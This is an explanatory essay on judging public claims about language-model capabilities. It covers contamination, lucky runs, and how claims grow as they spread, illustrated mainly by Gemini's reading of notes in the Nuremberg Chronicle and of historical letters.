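# How non-specialists test language models and publicise what they find

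## What a capability claim says and who makes it

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI model can do some kind of task. Companies make such claims when they release a model, researchers make them in papers, and members of the public make them online. For example, someone gives a chatbot an old cipher, a page of faded handwriting or an unsolved mathematical problem, gets an impressive answer, and posts it as proof of what AI can now do. Often the person posting has no training in the relevant field, and the people who share the post may have none either. Some of these claims have held up and others have failed, but readers can rarely tell which from the post alone.

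### The basic terms

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Many current models also accept images, search the web and run code. The best-known product of this kind is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

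The prompt is whatever the user gives the model, such as a question, a photograph, or a pasted document with instructions. A run is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. A model picks its words partly by chance, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers, one right and one wrong.

Elicitation is the work a tester does to get a model's best performance, through careful wording, worked examples, access to tools, or encouragement to try again. It matters because having an ability is different from showing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls the first competence and the second performance. A careless prompt can hide an ability that the model has, while a prompt full of hints can produce a good answer that is partly the user's own work. Two people can therefore honestly report opposite results from the same model.

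A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different models can be given the same test. The scoring usually depends on an answer key, which is a set of correct answers established without the model's help. Contamination spoils both benchmarks and casual tests. It occurs when the answer to a task, or a strong hint to it, is in the model's training data or on a web page the model can find. For example, if a scholar solved a cipher in a 1931 journal article that a library later put online, a model may reproduce the solution without deciphering anything. A user who believes the cipher is unsolved will see a correct answer and not know that the model copied it.

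### Two kinds of expertise

Judging a capability claim takes two kinds of knowledge. A person needs subject expertise to judge whether an answer in a field is right and whether it matters, and evaluation expertise to design a test of a model and draw sound conclusions from it.

Suppose a language model is being tested on transcribing a manor court roll, the record of a medieval lord's local court, written in heavily abbreviated Latin. A historian who has worked on such rolls for twenty years, but has never designed a test, will spot a misread abbreviation at once. She may also try one page in unusually neat handwriting and conclude that the model can read court rolls. An AI engineer who reads no Latin knows to try fifty pages and log every run, but can't tell whether the transcriptions are correct. A specialist in old handwriting who has also built a transcription benchmark can both design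 the test and mark the results. A hobbyist who has no Latin or testing experience can still usefully report exactly what the model produced, but can't say whether it is correct or how often it would be.

A non-specialist is someone who lacks subject expertise, evaluation expertise or both, so whether a person counts as one depends on the claim. The historian is a specialist on whether this page is right, but not on how the model will do with the next hundred. The reverse is true of the engineer. Subject expertise is also limited to its subject, so a mathematics professor is a non-specialist on claims about court rolls.

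Subject expertise shows in how people respond to a model's answers. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of scientific task, they did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. All three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and the sample includes only people who signed up for the plan, so the exact rate may not apply to other scientists. Still, the pattern fits people who know where an answer is likely to be wrong. Non-specialists can ask follow-up questions too, but they have less idea which parts of an answer to question.

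Evaluation expertise is easier to overlook, because asking a chatbot a question and reading the reply feels like something anyone can do. The literature on doing it well is large: *Evaluation Cards* (2026) drew 730 recommendations from 52 studies, on matters from the design of a test to the publication of its results, and the studies did not agree even on what "evaluation" covers. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe an ability directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, compare the problem to measurement in the social sciences and divide it into four levels. For the court roll they would look like this:

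- the background concept, a broad idea such as "reading medieval Latin";
- the systematized concept, a definition precise enough to test, such as expanding every abbreviation correctly in rolls of a given period;
- the measurement instrument, here a set of pages with a marking scheme;
- the measurements, the marks that each page receives.

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it. Someone who posts a single photograph with the caption "it reads medieval Latin" does the same. A job in AI is weak evidence of expertise in evaluation. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing, more than half of the benchmarks in a review by Bean and colleagues used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none. For slightly less than half, the developers reported no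 justification or evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

### Four claims in one post

A single post can contain four different claims. An existence claim is that the model did a thing at least once. A reliability claim is that it does a kind of task correctly at some stated rate. A comparison claim sets the model against another model or against people. A significance claim is that the result is new, difficult or important in its field. Here is an invented post that makes all four:

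> I gave the new model a photo of a 1320s manor court roll that nobody has ever transcribed. It produced a perfect transcription and translation in 40 seconds. It can read medieval Latin now, better than any other chatbot and better than most historians. The study of the Middle Ages will never be the same.

The smallest claim is one of existence, that on one run the model transcribed and translated one page without error. To support it, the author would have to publish the photograph, the exact prompt, the complete output and the name and version of the model. Someone who can read the handwriting would then have to transcribe the page independently, so that the output could be checked against their version. Without that check, "perfect" is only the author's impression, and an author who doesn't know Latin can judge only how confident and tidy the output looks. The claim that "nobody has ever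 transcribed" the page also needs checking, in printed editions as well as online. If an edition exists, the model still produced a correct transcription, but it may have reproduced the editor's. The existence claim would remain true even if the model failed on the next twenty pages.

"It can read medieval Latin now" is a far broader claim, but the author gives no success rate and doesn't specify the kind of task. One correct page is compatible with the model reading medieval Latin in general, reading only neat hands of the 1320s, or filling in stock phrases that court clerks often repeated. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, that descriptions which fit every case a tester has scored can give different predictions for the next one. To distinguish between these explanations, the author would need to run the model several times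 on each of a set of pages from different clerks and decades, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on how well the model read them. The author would also have to report the total number of runs, including failed and unpublished ones, because the best of many attempts doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

Running a task repeatedly shows both how often a model succeeds and how consistent it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task many times, take the share of successes, p, and score consistency as (2p − 1)², which they then average over all tasks. A model that transcribes a page correctly on every run scores 1, but so does a model that gets it wrong on every run. A model that is right eight times in ten scores 0.36, and one that is right half the time scores 0. Somebody deciding whether to trust the next transcription therefore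 needs the success rate as well as the consistency score. When Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in their measures of reliability. Newer models have since appeared, and the gap may have narrowed. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and comparing the scores, which the person who wrote the post could do in a few minutes.

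**Comparison.** The post contains two comparisons, and they need different evidence. For "better than any other chatbot", the rival models would have to receive the same pages, tools and number of attempts, and whoever marks the results should not know which model produced which. If the author spends an evening refining a prompt for one model and then pastes it once into another, the result mostly reflects that refinement. Wording can also reverse a ranking. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, rewrote coding problems to suit particular kinds of user and had AI judges compare the answers from that user's point of view. The preferred model changed in several pairings, while neutral rewording mostly left the order unchanged. For "better than most historians", the author would have to say which historians, how much time they would have and what dictionaries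 they could use. Outperforming most historians would mean little, because most never work with court rolls.

The claim that a language model has changed the study of the Middle Ages is a claim about significance, and testing the model cannot settle it. The answer depends on what historians already know, whether slow transcription holds them back, and what the page contains. A flawless transcription may reveal nothing more important than a twopence fine for a stray cow. Only subject experts can assess the claim, and their view may have little to do with how hard the task looked to an outsider.

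Good evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others, or a larger claim assembled from them. Reynolds states the principle that two inferences can each be well supported even when the chain joining them is not, because the first may not establish what the second assumes. Suppose one study shows that a model transcribes royal charters accurately, and another shows that editors work faster when they start from an accurate transcription. Together they don't show that the model will speed up an edition of court rolls, because nobody has measured its accuracy on court rolls. Reynolds also cites companies that made a related error by advertising legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because of how they had built the tools. Magesh and colleagues later tested such tools, following a plan they had registered in advance,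 and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Why so many people run their own tests

Testing a model informally costs almost nothing. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it priced Luna, the low-cost version, at a fifth of the price of Sol, the strongest. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), the company cut Luna's price by 80% before the end of the month, to about a twenty-fifth of Sol's original price.

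Published benchmarks have little to do with what most people want a model for. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, and 86% had come across a model that felt markedly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The quality the volunteers most often found missing from benchmarks was fit with their own work and style. Nearly all of them were AI experts or other technical people, so the survey is a poor guide to hobbyists. But it does show that people who understand benchmarks also vibe-test models, which means trying them informally with their own prompts and judging the answers by impression.

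OpenAI put its active users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) estimated from a random sample of conversations that roughly 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending about 8.4 million messages, and the company repeated both figures in July. A message counts as advanced if it is oriented toward research and a competent answer takes graduate-level or research-level expertise. OpenAI describes these users as researchers, but the definition covers only the question, so the estimate doesn't show how many of the people asking could judge the reply. It also excludes history, languages and every other subject outside the sciences and mathematics, and so doesn't count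 the hobbyist with the court roll.

Readers should not assume that a surprising claim from one of these users is false. In January 2026, the best result OpenAI gave for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, was 31%. By July, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gave a figure of 83%. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries by the company's models. One bears on the Kakeya conjecture in harmonic analysis, one concerns the existence of quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong nuclear force) as a mathematical object, and one shows that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, is false.

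## How a private trial becomes a public claim

In December 2025 the GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world and has had support from Google, published a blog post about handwritten notes in a copy of the Nuremberg Chronicle, an illustrated history of the world printed in 1493. At the bottom of a page about the biblical patriarch Abraham, an early owner had drawn four circles and written a few abbreviated Latin words and a Roman numeral in each. *Gemini As Indiana Jones* announced that Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had worked out what the circles meant. By 7 January, news sites were reporting that AI had solved a centuries-old riddle. GDELT published the prompt, the full output and the price, so readers can trace the claim from the original prompt to the news reports.

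### The prompt and the answer

GDELT gave Gemini five images, one of the double page and one close-up of each circle. GDELT told Gemini that a previous owner had drawn the circles, that the text was Latin and probably dated from between 1493 and the 1600s, and that the notes related to the printed page. It asked Gemini to transcribe and translate each note, using the page to decipher it, and to explain the note's meaning and importance. The answer cost about 2.6 cents.

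GDELT wrote that Gemini had done this "without any human assistance of any kind". But the prompt supplied the language, the rough date and the place to look for the explanation. Although these hints were reasonable, they meant the trial tested whether Gemini could interpret the notes once pointed to the relevant text, which is easier than finding the connection alone.

The answer depends on how medieval scholars counted the years since the Creation. They added up the ages of the patriarchs, but the Hebrew Bible and the Septuagint, its ancient Greek translation, give different ages and so different dates for the same event. According to Gemini's output, the circles contained two pairs of dates for Abraham's birth. One pair followed the Septuagint and put the birth 3184 years after the Creation, in 2015 BC. The other followed the Hebrew Bible and put it 2040 years after the Creation, in 1915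 BC. The output's explanation was that the owner had noticed the conflicting dates in the printed text and converted both to years BC.

GDELT called this the first plausible explanation of the notes and wrote that Gemini had ended up "solving the mystery entirely". In the next paragraph it conceded that Gemini had misread a few of the dates, which affected its precise answers, but did not say which ones. This is a large concession because the circles contain little except dates. A misread numeral might undermine the claim that the owner was comparing the Greek and Hebrew Bibles, even though the general idea that someone was working on chronology could still hold.

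### Checking the dates

GDELT also published the running summary of its reasoning that Gemini displays. According to the summary, Gemini at one point read the number in the fourth circle as 2015, then as 1940, 1945 and 1920, before settling on 1915. The summary describes 1920 as "confirmed" after an examination of the handwriting. Gemini first read the second circle as 2085, rejected that as an impossible date for Abraham, and eventually settled on 2015, which is also 5199, a traditional date BC for the Creation, minus 3184.

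Palaeographers, the specialists who read and date old handwriting, also use context to choose between possible readings. But if the expected date helped to choose the reading, the match between them is weak evidence that the reading is right. This problem is worse for the Hebrew pair. 2040 and 1915 BC refer to the same event only if the Creation happened in 3955 BC, and Gemini got that year by adding its own two readings together. Earlier, when it read the last circle as 1920, it got 3960 in the same way, and any other pair of numbers would also have given some date for the Creation.

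GDELT then asked Gemini to transcribe and translate the whole double page. Gemini gave the printed Hebrew date of Abraham's birth as 2043, but its earlier answer had quoted the page as giving 2040. A printed number should be easier to read than the handwriting.

Other texts of the period allow a rough check without palaeography. *The First Age of the World*, an English translation of an earlier chapter of the Chronicle, gives the years from the Creation to the Flood by both counts. *Aetas mundi*, the Gesamtkatalog der Wiegendrucke's entry for an early printed Latin sheet, quotes the years from the Flood to Abraham. The medieval historian Bede gives the same two Hebrew figures in a translation on the website Elfinspell.

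| | Greek count | Hebrew count |
|---|---|---|
| Creation to the Flood | 2242 | 1656 |
| The Flood to Abraham | 942 | 292 |
| Creation to Abraham | 3184 | 1948 |
| Gemini's first answer | 3184 | 2040 |

The Greek date is exactly right. The Hebrew date is 92 years later than the usual one, so either the Chronicle departs from the usual count on this page or Gemini misread it.

There is another possible interpretation of the figures, which GDELT did not consider. Abraham was 100 years old when his son Isaac was born, according to Isidore of Seville, one of the authorities the Chronicle follows for its chronology. On the Greek count, that puts Isaac's birth 3284 years after the Creation. Subtracting 3284 from 5199 gives 1915 BC, the date Gemini read in the fourth circle. If the third circle contained 3284, all four notes would come from the Greek count, one pair for Abraham and one for Isaac.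 The hundred years between the two BC dates would then be Abraham's age, and the owner would not have been comparing Bibles. However, Gemini would have to have badly misread the third circle, since 3284 is a much longer Roman numeral than 2040. Someone who can read the handwriting could probably settle the matter in a few minutes.

GDELT also asked for a "detailed expert-level handwriting analysis". Gemini's answer described the writer as probably a German scholar or cleric of the early to mid sixteenth century, and commented on the ink, the pen and the writer's confidence. It mentioned traces of bastarda, a Gothic style of handwriting, although the reasoning summary had ruled out that style. The summary had also mentioned Italy as a likely origin. All of these statements are written in the same assured tone.

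GDELT reported no independent check of either answer. It did not name the experts who had failed to explain the notes or say how long they had spent on them. No palaeographer appears to have published an assessment since. Even the existence claim is therefore still unproven. GDELT did show that a model could produce a coherent interpretation, with at least one date that checks out, for less than three cents. It also deserves credit for publishing enough material for other people to find the problems.

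### How the story changed

On 1 January 2026 the technology news site SiliconANGLE covered the post in *Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro helps solve longstanding mystery in the Nuremberg Chronicle*. The headline's "helps solve" is more modest than GDELT's "Deciphered", but the article makes stronger claims than GDELT did. GDELT had written that "several experts who reviewed the page" could not explain the notes. The SiliconANGLE reporter wrote that the notes had left "scholars stumped as to their meaning for centuries", which implies a long history of failed attempts. GDELT had offered no evidence of one. The reporter also wrote that explanations of the notes had previously "lacked consensus", as if historians had published rival theories.

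GDELT had acknowledged that the misread dates affected the precise answers, but the same SiliconANGLE article called them "minor numerical errors" and described the values as off by small margins. The article added that the interpretation fitted known medieval approaches to chronology. It quoted no historian who said so, and its one long quotation came from GDELT.

The Indian news site News9Live followed on 7 January with *Google's Gemini 3.0 decodes 500 year old handwritten notes* (2026), which called the notes a "centuries-old riddle" and said they had baffled researchers "over the decades". It also changed GDELT into a group of researchers who worked on historical documents, and credited historians with discovering the circles. These changes implied an expertise in the subject that GDELT had never claimed. A reader who first saw the story here would reasonably assume that historians had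 run the test and were satisfied with the answer.

The GDELT Project then published a short post, *Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro helps solve longstanding mystery in the Nuremberg Chronicle*, which celebrates SiliconANGLE's article and links to it. The post doesn't correct the statement that scholars had been stumped for centuries. To GDELT's readers, the article could look like outside confirmation, although SiliconANGLE had relied on GDELT for everything it knew about the experiment.

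Some readers objected almost at once. In a thread from the programmers' forum Hacker News, republished on the site frontpage, several people asked who the experts were and why nobody had verified the answer. One found the answer sensible but said there had never been a mystery, because the Latin means "in the year of the world" and the page prints conflicting dates for Abraham. Another distrusted the handwriting analysis because they had seen the same model confidently invent a transcription of some Braille. A third replied that a blog post need not meet the standards of a peer-reviewed journal. The commenters were anonymous and none identified themselves as a palaeographer, so their doubts don't prove that Gemini was wrong. But they asked for the right evidence, which the news articles had not done.

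Users of the forum Lemmy had a similar argument. SkaveRat pointed out that SiliconANGLE's article never mentioned any verification. The person who had posted the link answered that a model's output is a starting point for a human to evaluate. Another user replied that most readers would assume the evaluation had already happened. Both points are fair. GDELT's post could be useful to a historian as a hypothesis, but a headline about a solved mystery doesn't present it as one.

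### The usual steps and who benefits

Many public claims about AI begin when someone chooses a task, tries it on one or more models, selects an output and gives it a headline. Other people then spread the claim, and sometimes somebody corrects it. The claim can end up stronger than the evidence supports without anyone lying, if each person passes on the most interesting part of what they received and leaves out some of the rest.

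The choice of task matters because outsiders tend to be impressed by anything old, handwritten or in Latin, while historians use other criteria. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, recommends problems that experts have already identified as needing solutions, that have available data, and that have clearly provable or disprovable answers. The notes in the Chronicle meet these criteria poorly. GDELT cited no historian who had listed them as an open problem. An expert could check the numerals, but it may be impossible to establish why the owner wrote them.

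After choosing a task, people often keep trying until a model succeeds. Another *Gemini As Indiana Jones* post by the GDELT Project describes a 1583 book of Cicero whose binding contains pages of an older Bible. GDELT says it had long failed to identify the Bible with earlier models, but succeeded with Gemini 3.0. Retrying an old task with a new model is sensible, and GDELT was open about the failures in that post. In the Chronicle post, however, it didn't disclose how many runs it had made or whether it had tried earlier models on the notes. Readers therefore can't tell whether the published answer is typical or the best of several.

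Testers also choose which results to publish, and a success makes a better post than a failure. The GDELT Project publishes failures too. In its *Gemini For Museums* series, it tried to restore the faded colours of a 1607 map with several image models and concluded that general-purpose models were not yet good enough for the job. News coverage can still leave such failures out, because a journalist looking for a story will pick the solved mystery over the map.

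A headline such as "Model solves 500-year-old mystery" will attract more readers than "Model suggests plausible reading, with some wrong dates". The person who ran the test gains those readers and a reputation for discovering things early. GDELT itself used more careful wording in another post in the same *Gemini For Museums* series, on handwritten notes in a book from 1539. The post credits Gemini with deciphering one note and offering "key hints and insights to help a human researcher" with the other. This claim makes a duller headline, but a palaeographer could accept it without conceding that the problem is solved.

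Several groups benefit when a claim spreads. A technology site gets a story that a reporter can write from a single blog post, without consulting a palaeographer. The company that made the model gets publicity it didn't have to produce. There is no sign that Google had any part in GDELT's post or the articles about it, but it benefited from them. People who share the story can look well informed. Sceptics have incentives too, because forum users reward quick dismissals as readily as excited announcements, and neither requires expertise in palaeography.

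Money and anxiety enlarge the audience for claims about AI. Alex Hanna, a sociologist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that AI hype depends on the fear of being left behind by not adopting the technology. The programme's host described a cycle in which large promises attract investment and the investment produces more hype. Both were speaking generally, not about the Chronicle, but their accounts help to explain why a story about four marginal notes could interest people who had never heard of the book, once the notes were treated as evidence about how fast AI was improving.

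The people best able to check a claim usually have the least to gain from doing so. A palaeographer might spend an afternoon on the circles and conclude that Gemini had read three correctly and that the explanation was reasonable but not very important. This would be useful to know, but few people would share it. Specialists will probably spend their time on other work unless the claim interests them or someone pays them to check it.

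Later claims about historical discoveries may still be true. The Chronicle trial is a year old and used a model that Google has since replaced. *Tracing Nazi-seized artworks using Gemini 4* (Breen, 2026) cites a historian's report that GPT-6.2 Astra identified the anonymous author of an 1808 sketchbook about the North American fur trade. Based on his own experiments, Breen believes that similar finds are now possible in almost every area of history. He is a historian, so his opinion on this is better evidence than a technology site's. But stories of real discoveries will go through the same steps as GDELT's post and can be exaggerated in the same ways.

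### How far corrections travel

Most research on corrections concerns scientific papers, because journals publish formal retractions that researchers can count. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) describes a study by researchers there and at the University of Michigan, who tracked online attention to 3,851 retracted papers over time and compared it with attention to similar unretracted papers. The retracted papers had often circulated widely in the news and on social media, and received more attention than the others. Interest in the findings had usually faded by the time of the retraction. A retraction that late can warn future readers, but it reaches few of the people who saw the original claim.

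The same researchers found that Twitter users were more critical of the papers that journals later retracted than of the others. Early objections may therefore help predict which claims will fail, even when they come from people with no official role. The threads about the Chronicle contained early objections of this kind, although a complaint about missing evidence is weaker than one that identifies an error.

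Widely believed claims may be easier to correct than obscure ones. *Retraction Models and Data* (2026) sets out to test this prediction, which comes from earlier computer simulations of how information spreads through social networks, against records of citations and media attention. The simulations assume that people pass on what is relevant to their listeners. A new finding is relevant to almost anyone, while news of its retraction matters mainly to people who already believe the finding. The retraction can therefore pass from one believer to the next if there are many of them, but it soon stops if they are few and scattered. The prediction is compatible with the Northwestern finding, because a correction to a famous claim could spread further than a correction to an obscure one and still arrive too late.

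When an OpenAI executive posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mathematicians objected publicly and he withdrew the post within days. His claim reached a large audience that included people who knew the problems well, while the Chronicle story had a smaller audience, apparently with no specialists in it.

A blog post also has no equivalent of a journal's retraction notice. GDELT could add a correction to its post, but that would not change the articles by SiliconANGLE and News9Live, or the copies on other sites. A palaeographer who found that the third circle read 3284 would have to persuade each publisher separately to make a correction. Anyone who had seen only a shared headline would probably never hear about the correction.

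## What one published answer can show

Even when nobody exaggerates a result along the way, readers still have to decide what it implies. The usual inference is that the model did this, so it can do things like this. It has four premises:

- The answer is right.
- The model worked it out, and did not copy it or get it from the user.
- The success was not a lucky run or the best of many.
- The task is a fair sample of "things like this".

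A right answer that the model worked out for itself shows that the model can solve that problem. Showing that it can do so reliably also requires that the run was typical and the task representative, and a single post rarely contains evidence of either.

A dispute about old handwriting is a good test of all four. In November 2025, a week after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the historian Dan Cohen (2025) published *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, in which he tested the model on three letters in English. The mathematician George Boole wrote one to his sister in 1850. Charles Carroll, who had signed the American Declaration of Independence, wrote another to Alexander Hamilton in 1799, and Jane Austen wrote the third to her sister in 1808. Cohen said that Gemini had transcribed Boole's letter "perfectly" and called its transcription of Carroll's "another perfect job".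 Where Austen had turned her page sideways and written across her own lines, Gemini gave a few sentences and reported that the rest was obscured. In his subtitle, Cohen declared that one of the hardest problems in the digital humanities (the use of computing in subjects such as history) had finally been solved.

Cohen had subject expertise, having learned to read Boole's handwriting for a book. His evidence for the subtitle was still only three letters.

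### Errors in the "perfect" transcriptions

Alix Chagué, who researches automatic transcription, replied within days. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* (Chagué, 2025) identifies errors in both of the transcriptions that Cohen had called perfect. Boole had split the word "occasionally" over two lines, and Gemini added a separate word, "try", after it. In the Carroll letter, Gemini wrote that the author had crossed out "transmitted" and gave a possible reason, but according to Chagué he hadn't crossed it out.

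These are small errors. Gemini's transcription of the Boole letter runs to about 180 words, and a reader would lose nothing from one extra word that Gemini had marked as doubtful. The invented deletion is worse, because historians use deletions as evidence of an author's second thoughts, and Gemini's explanation made it sound convincing.

How much an error matters depends on the use. Cohen mainly wanted archives that people could search and read, for which an occasional wrong word is tolerable. In American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), an editor who publishes the letters of two American presidents was also impressed by Gemini 3 Pro. But the model read "Vetos" as "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills, which an authoritative edition could not allow. Some errors make a transcription read more smoothly, so someone who judges it by smoothness will count them as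 successes. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, found that models silently and inconsistently correct an author's spelling. One model corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees", but kept the misspelling "permamentes".

Chagué also questioned Cohen's claim that the best of the older handwriting software struggled to get 80% of words right. She transcribed the two Boole pages herself, with some help from Gemini's transcription, and used her version to score the Transkribus output that Cohen had published. Transkribus, a widely used specialised program, got about 95% of characters and 88% of words right. Gemini was still clearly better on this letter, but by less than Cohen's figure implied.

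However, Chagué's measurement covers only one double page, so it can't show that Cohen's general figure was wrong. Mark Humphries, a historian who has tested models on handwriting for several years, gives a figure close to Cohen's in Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. He says Transkribus gets about 20% of words wrong on English documents when nobody has trained it on similar pages.

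### What the model could have seen before

Chagué pointed out that Cohen had not chosen documents he knew to be unpublished. The Cork archive that holds Boole's letter has a summary of it online, which mentions that his life has become monotonous and that he urges his sister to visit. Exposure to this summary would make a model favour some readings of the handwriting over others. The text of the other two letters is itself online. *A Man of Much Honor & Integrity*, on the Papers of the War Department site from which Cohen took the Carroll letter, gives an undated transcription. *Letters of Jane Austen*, Lord Brabourne's nineteenth-century edition, includes the letter about Canterbury that Cohen used.

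None of this proves that Gemini copied anything. Harvard's *Autograph letter signed to Cassandra Austen*, another online transcription, has "Elizabeth and Louisa" where Gemini's version wrongly has "Mr. K. Valpy" and a question mark. A model reproducing that text from memory should have got the names right.

*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, includes a direct test for memorisation. It asked four models to fill 60 gaps, each made by removing a phrase from a 100-word passage. The passages came from the benchmark's historical sources, which were chosen to avoid well-known authors and works. The models failed on all 240 attempts. A text can therefore be old and publicly available without a model being able to recall it, though a newer model might do better.

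A model can also have seen much of the answer even when the document is new to it. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examined a test of 50 sentences for a program that translates Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. For 16 of them, the exact German answer was also in the training data, partly because ancient inscriptions repeat the same offering formulas and titles of gods. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the correct translation, the program scored 77.9 on those 16 sentences and 39.6 on the 25 clean ones. The score for the whole test, 47.3, therefore overstated how well the program translated new text.

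The best protection against copying is a document that has never been online. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) used previously unpublished eighteenth-century Russian texts, which were kept offline while companies were training the models. An individual can do the same with a family letter. In the comments on Languagehat's *AI and handwriting recognition*, which discusses Cohen's post, one person reported almost perfect results on unpublished manuscripts in a language other than English, except that the model had made up a crossed-out word where the page had only one letter. This is one anonymous report, but it suggests that Gemini's success with Cohen's letters didn't depend on copying, and that the invented deletion in the Carroll letter was not a one-off.

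The user can also supply part of the answer, as GDELT did when it told Gemini where to look for the meaning of the notes in the Nuremberg Chronicle. Cohen's request for a transcription included no hints about the answer.

### Lucky runs and small numbers

Suppose that a model can read a certain kind of letter correctly only once in every hundred attempts, and that 300 people try it once each. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

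1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%,

and on average three people will have one. Those three post their results, while most of the others close the window and forget about it. Nobody has lied, but the public record now consists of a few impressive successes by a model that fails 99% of the time.

One person who makes 300 attempts and posts the best can create the same impression. Making many attempts is harmless unless someone looks at the answers before deciding which to publish. In Generative History's *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, from October 2025, Humphries described resubmitting a page 30 times or more to reach an unreleased model, whose answers Google's website offered only occasionally. His retries did not inflate the result, because he was not discarding that model's bad answers.

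A few attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, even if the tester reports all of them. Suppose someone makes three attempts and all succeed. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 29% to 100%. The lower limit is the rate at which three attempts would all succeed only 2.5% of the time (p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29). After a single successful attempt, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester decided in advance how many to make.

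If Cohen's Boole and Carroll letters count as successes and his Austen letter as a failure, two out of three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 9% and 99%. Even that range would apply only to letters like these, and only if he had chosen the three at random.

Results can also vary widely between runs of a professional test. The RISE Humanities Data Benchmark, hosted by the University of Basel, includes a task of extracting names and places from the minutes of company meetings. In late 2026 it listed two runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 from the same week, with scores of 92.0 and 25.4 out of 100. Different settings may explain the gap, but anyone who saw only one score would have badly misjudged the other.

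The same arithmetic applies to failures. One failure is compatible with any success rate up to 97.5%, and ten failures in a row with a rate as high as 31%. A failure is also weak evidence because a better prompt or different settings might have produced a success. Humphries found that Gemini 3 Pro's transcription scores were up to 75% better when he set its "thinking", the reasoning it does before answering, to the minimum. He also warned that the version in Google's app was very different from the one he had tested through the programming interface. Someone who pastes a letter into the app and gets nonsense has shown only that one attempt failed, which isn't enough to conclude that AI can't read old handwriting. Similarly, the errors Chagué found show that two transcriptions weren't "perfect", but they don't show that Gemini is bad at reading letters.

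### How plausible the claim was beforehand

Two people can read the same post, reason correctly and reach different conclusions, because they started with different beliefs. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a post that offers a plausible-looking transcription without an independent check is three times as likely if the model can do the task as if it can't. A reader who gave the claim a 2% chance started with odds of 2 to 98. The post triples them to 6 to 98, or about 6%, so this reader should still think the claim is probably false. A reader who gave it a 40% chance started with odds of 40 to 60 and should move to 120 to 60, or about 67%,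 which makes the claim probably true.

As models improve, reports of their successes become easier to believe. On the documents that Humphries uses for testing, Google's Gemini 1.5 got about 20% of words wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11% wrong, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro got about 4% wrong. A report in 2023 that a chatbot had accurately transcribed a page of eighteenth-century English handwriting deserved a good deal of suspicion, but the same report in December 2026 is believable even if its evidence is no better. People who still judge AI by what it could do a few years ago will dismiss many true claims.

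However, a starting belief has to be about the right kind of task. Progress on English letters is a reason to expect some progress on medieval Arabic, but not the same accuracy. The belief should also come from evidence other than similar posts, because those were all selected in the same way.

Selection can make a post almost worthless as evidence. In the example of the 300 people, at least one success would almost certainly appear online if the model were reliable, but the probability would still be 95% if the model succeeded only once in a hundred attempts. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.05 instead of 3, so a reader who began at 40% should move to about 41%.

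### From three letters to handwriting in general

Chagué mainly objected to the scope of Cohen's subtitle. He had tested Gemini on English letters from a period of about fifty years, written by people whose lives or correspondence scholars had already published. She added that, because Gemini did not finish the Austen letter, its success applied only to simple layouts. Gemini might well be able to do more, but she thought Cohen had not shown it.

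Humphries had much stronger evidence for a similar headline. He and his colleague Lianne Leddy ran Gemini 3 Pro ten times on each of 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The documents totalled about 10,000 words and included letters, legal documents, minutes and journals from Britain and North America. Humphries and Leddy chose them to represent the material they usually work with, and tried to avoid anything in the models' training data.

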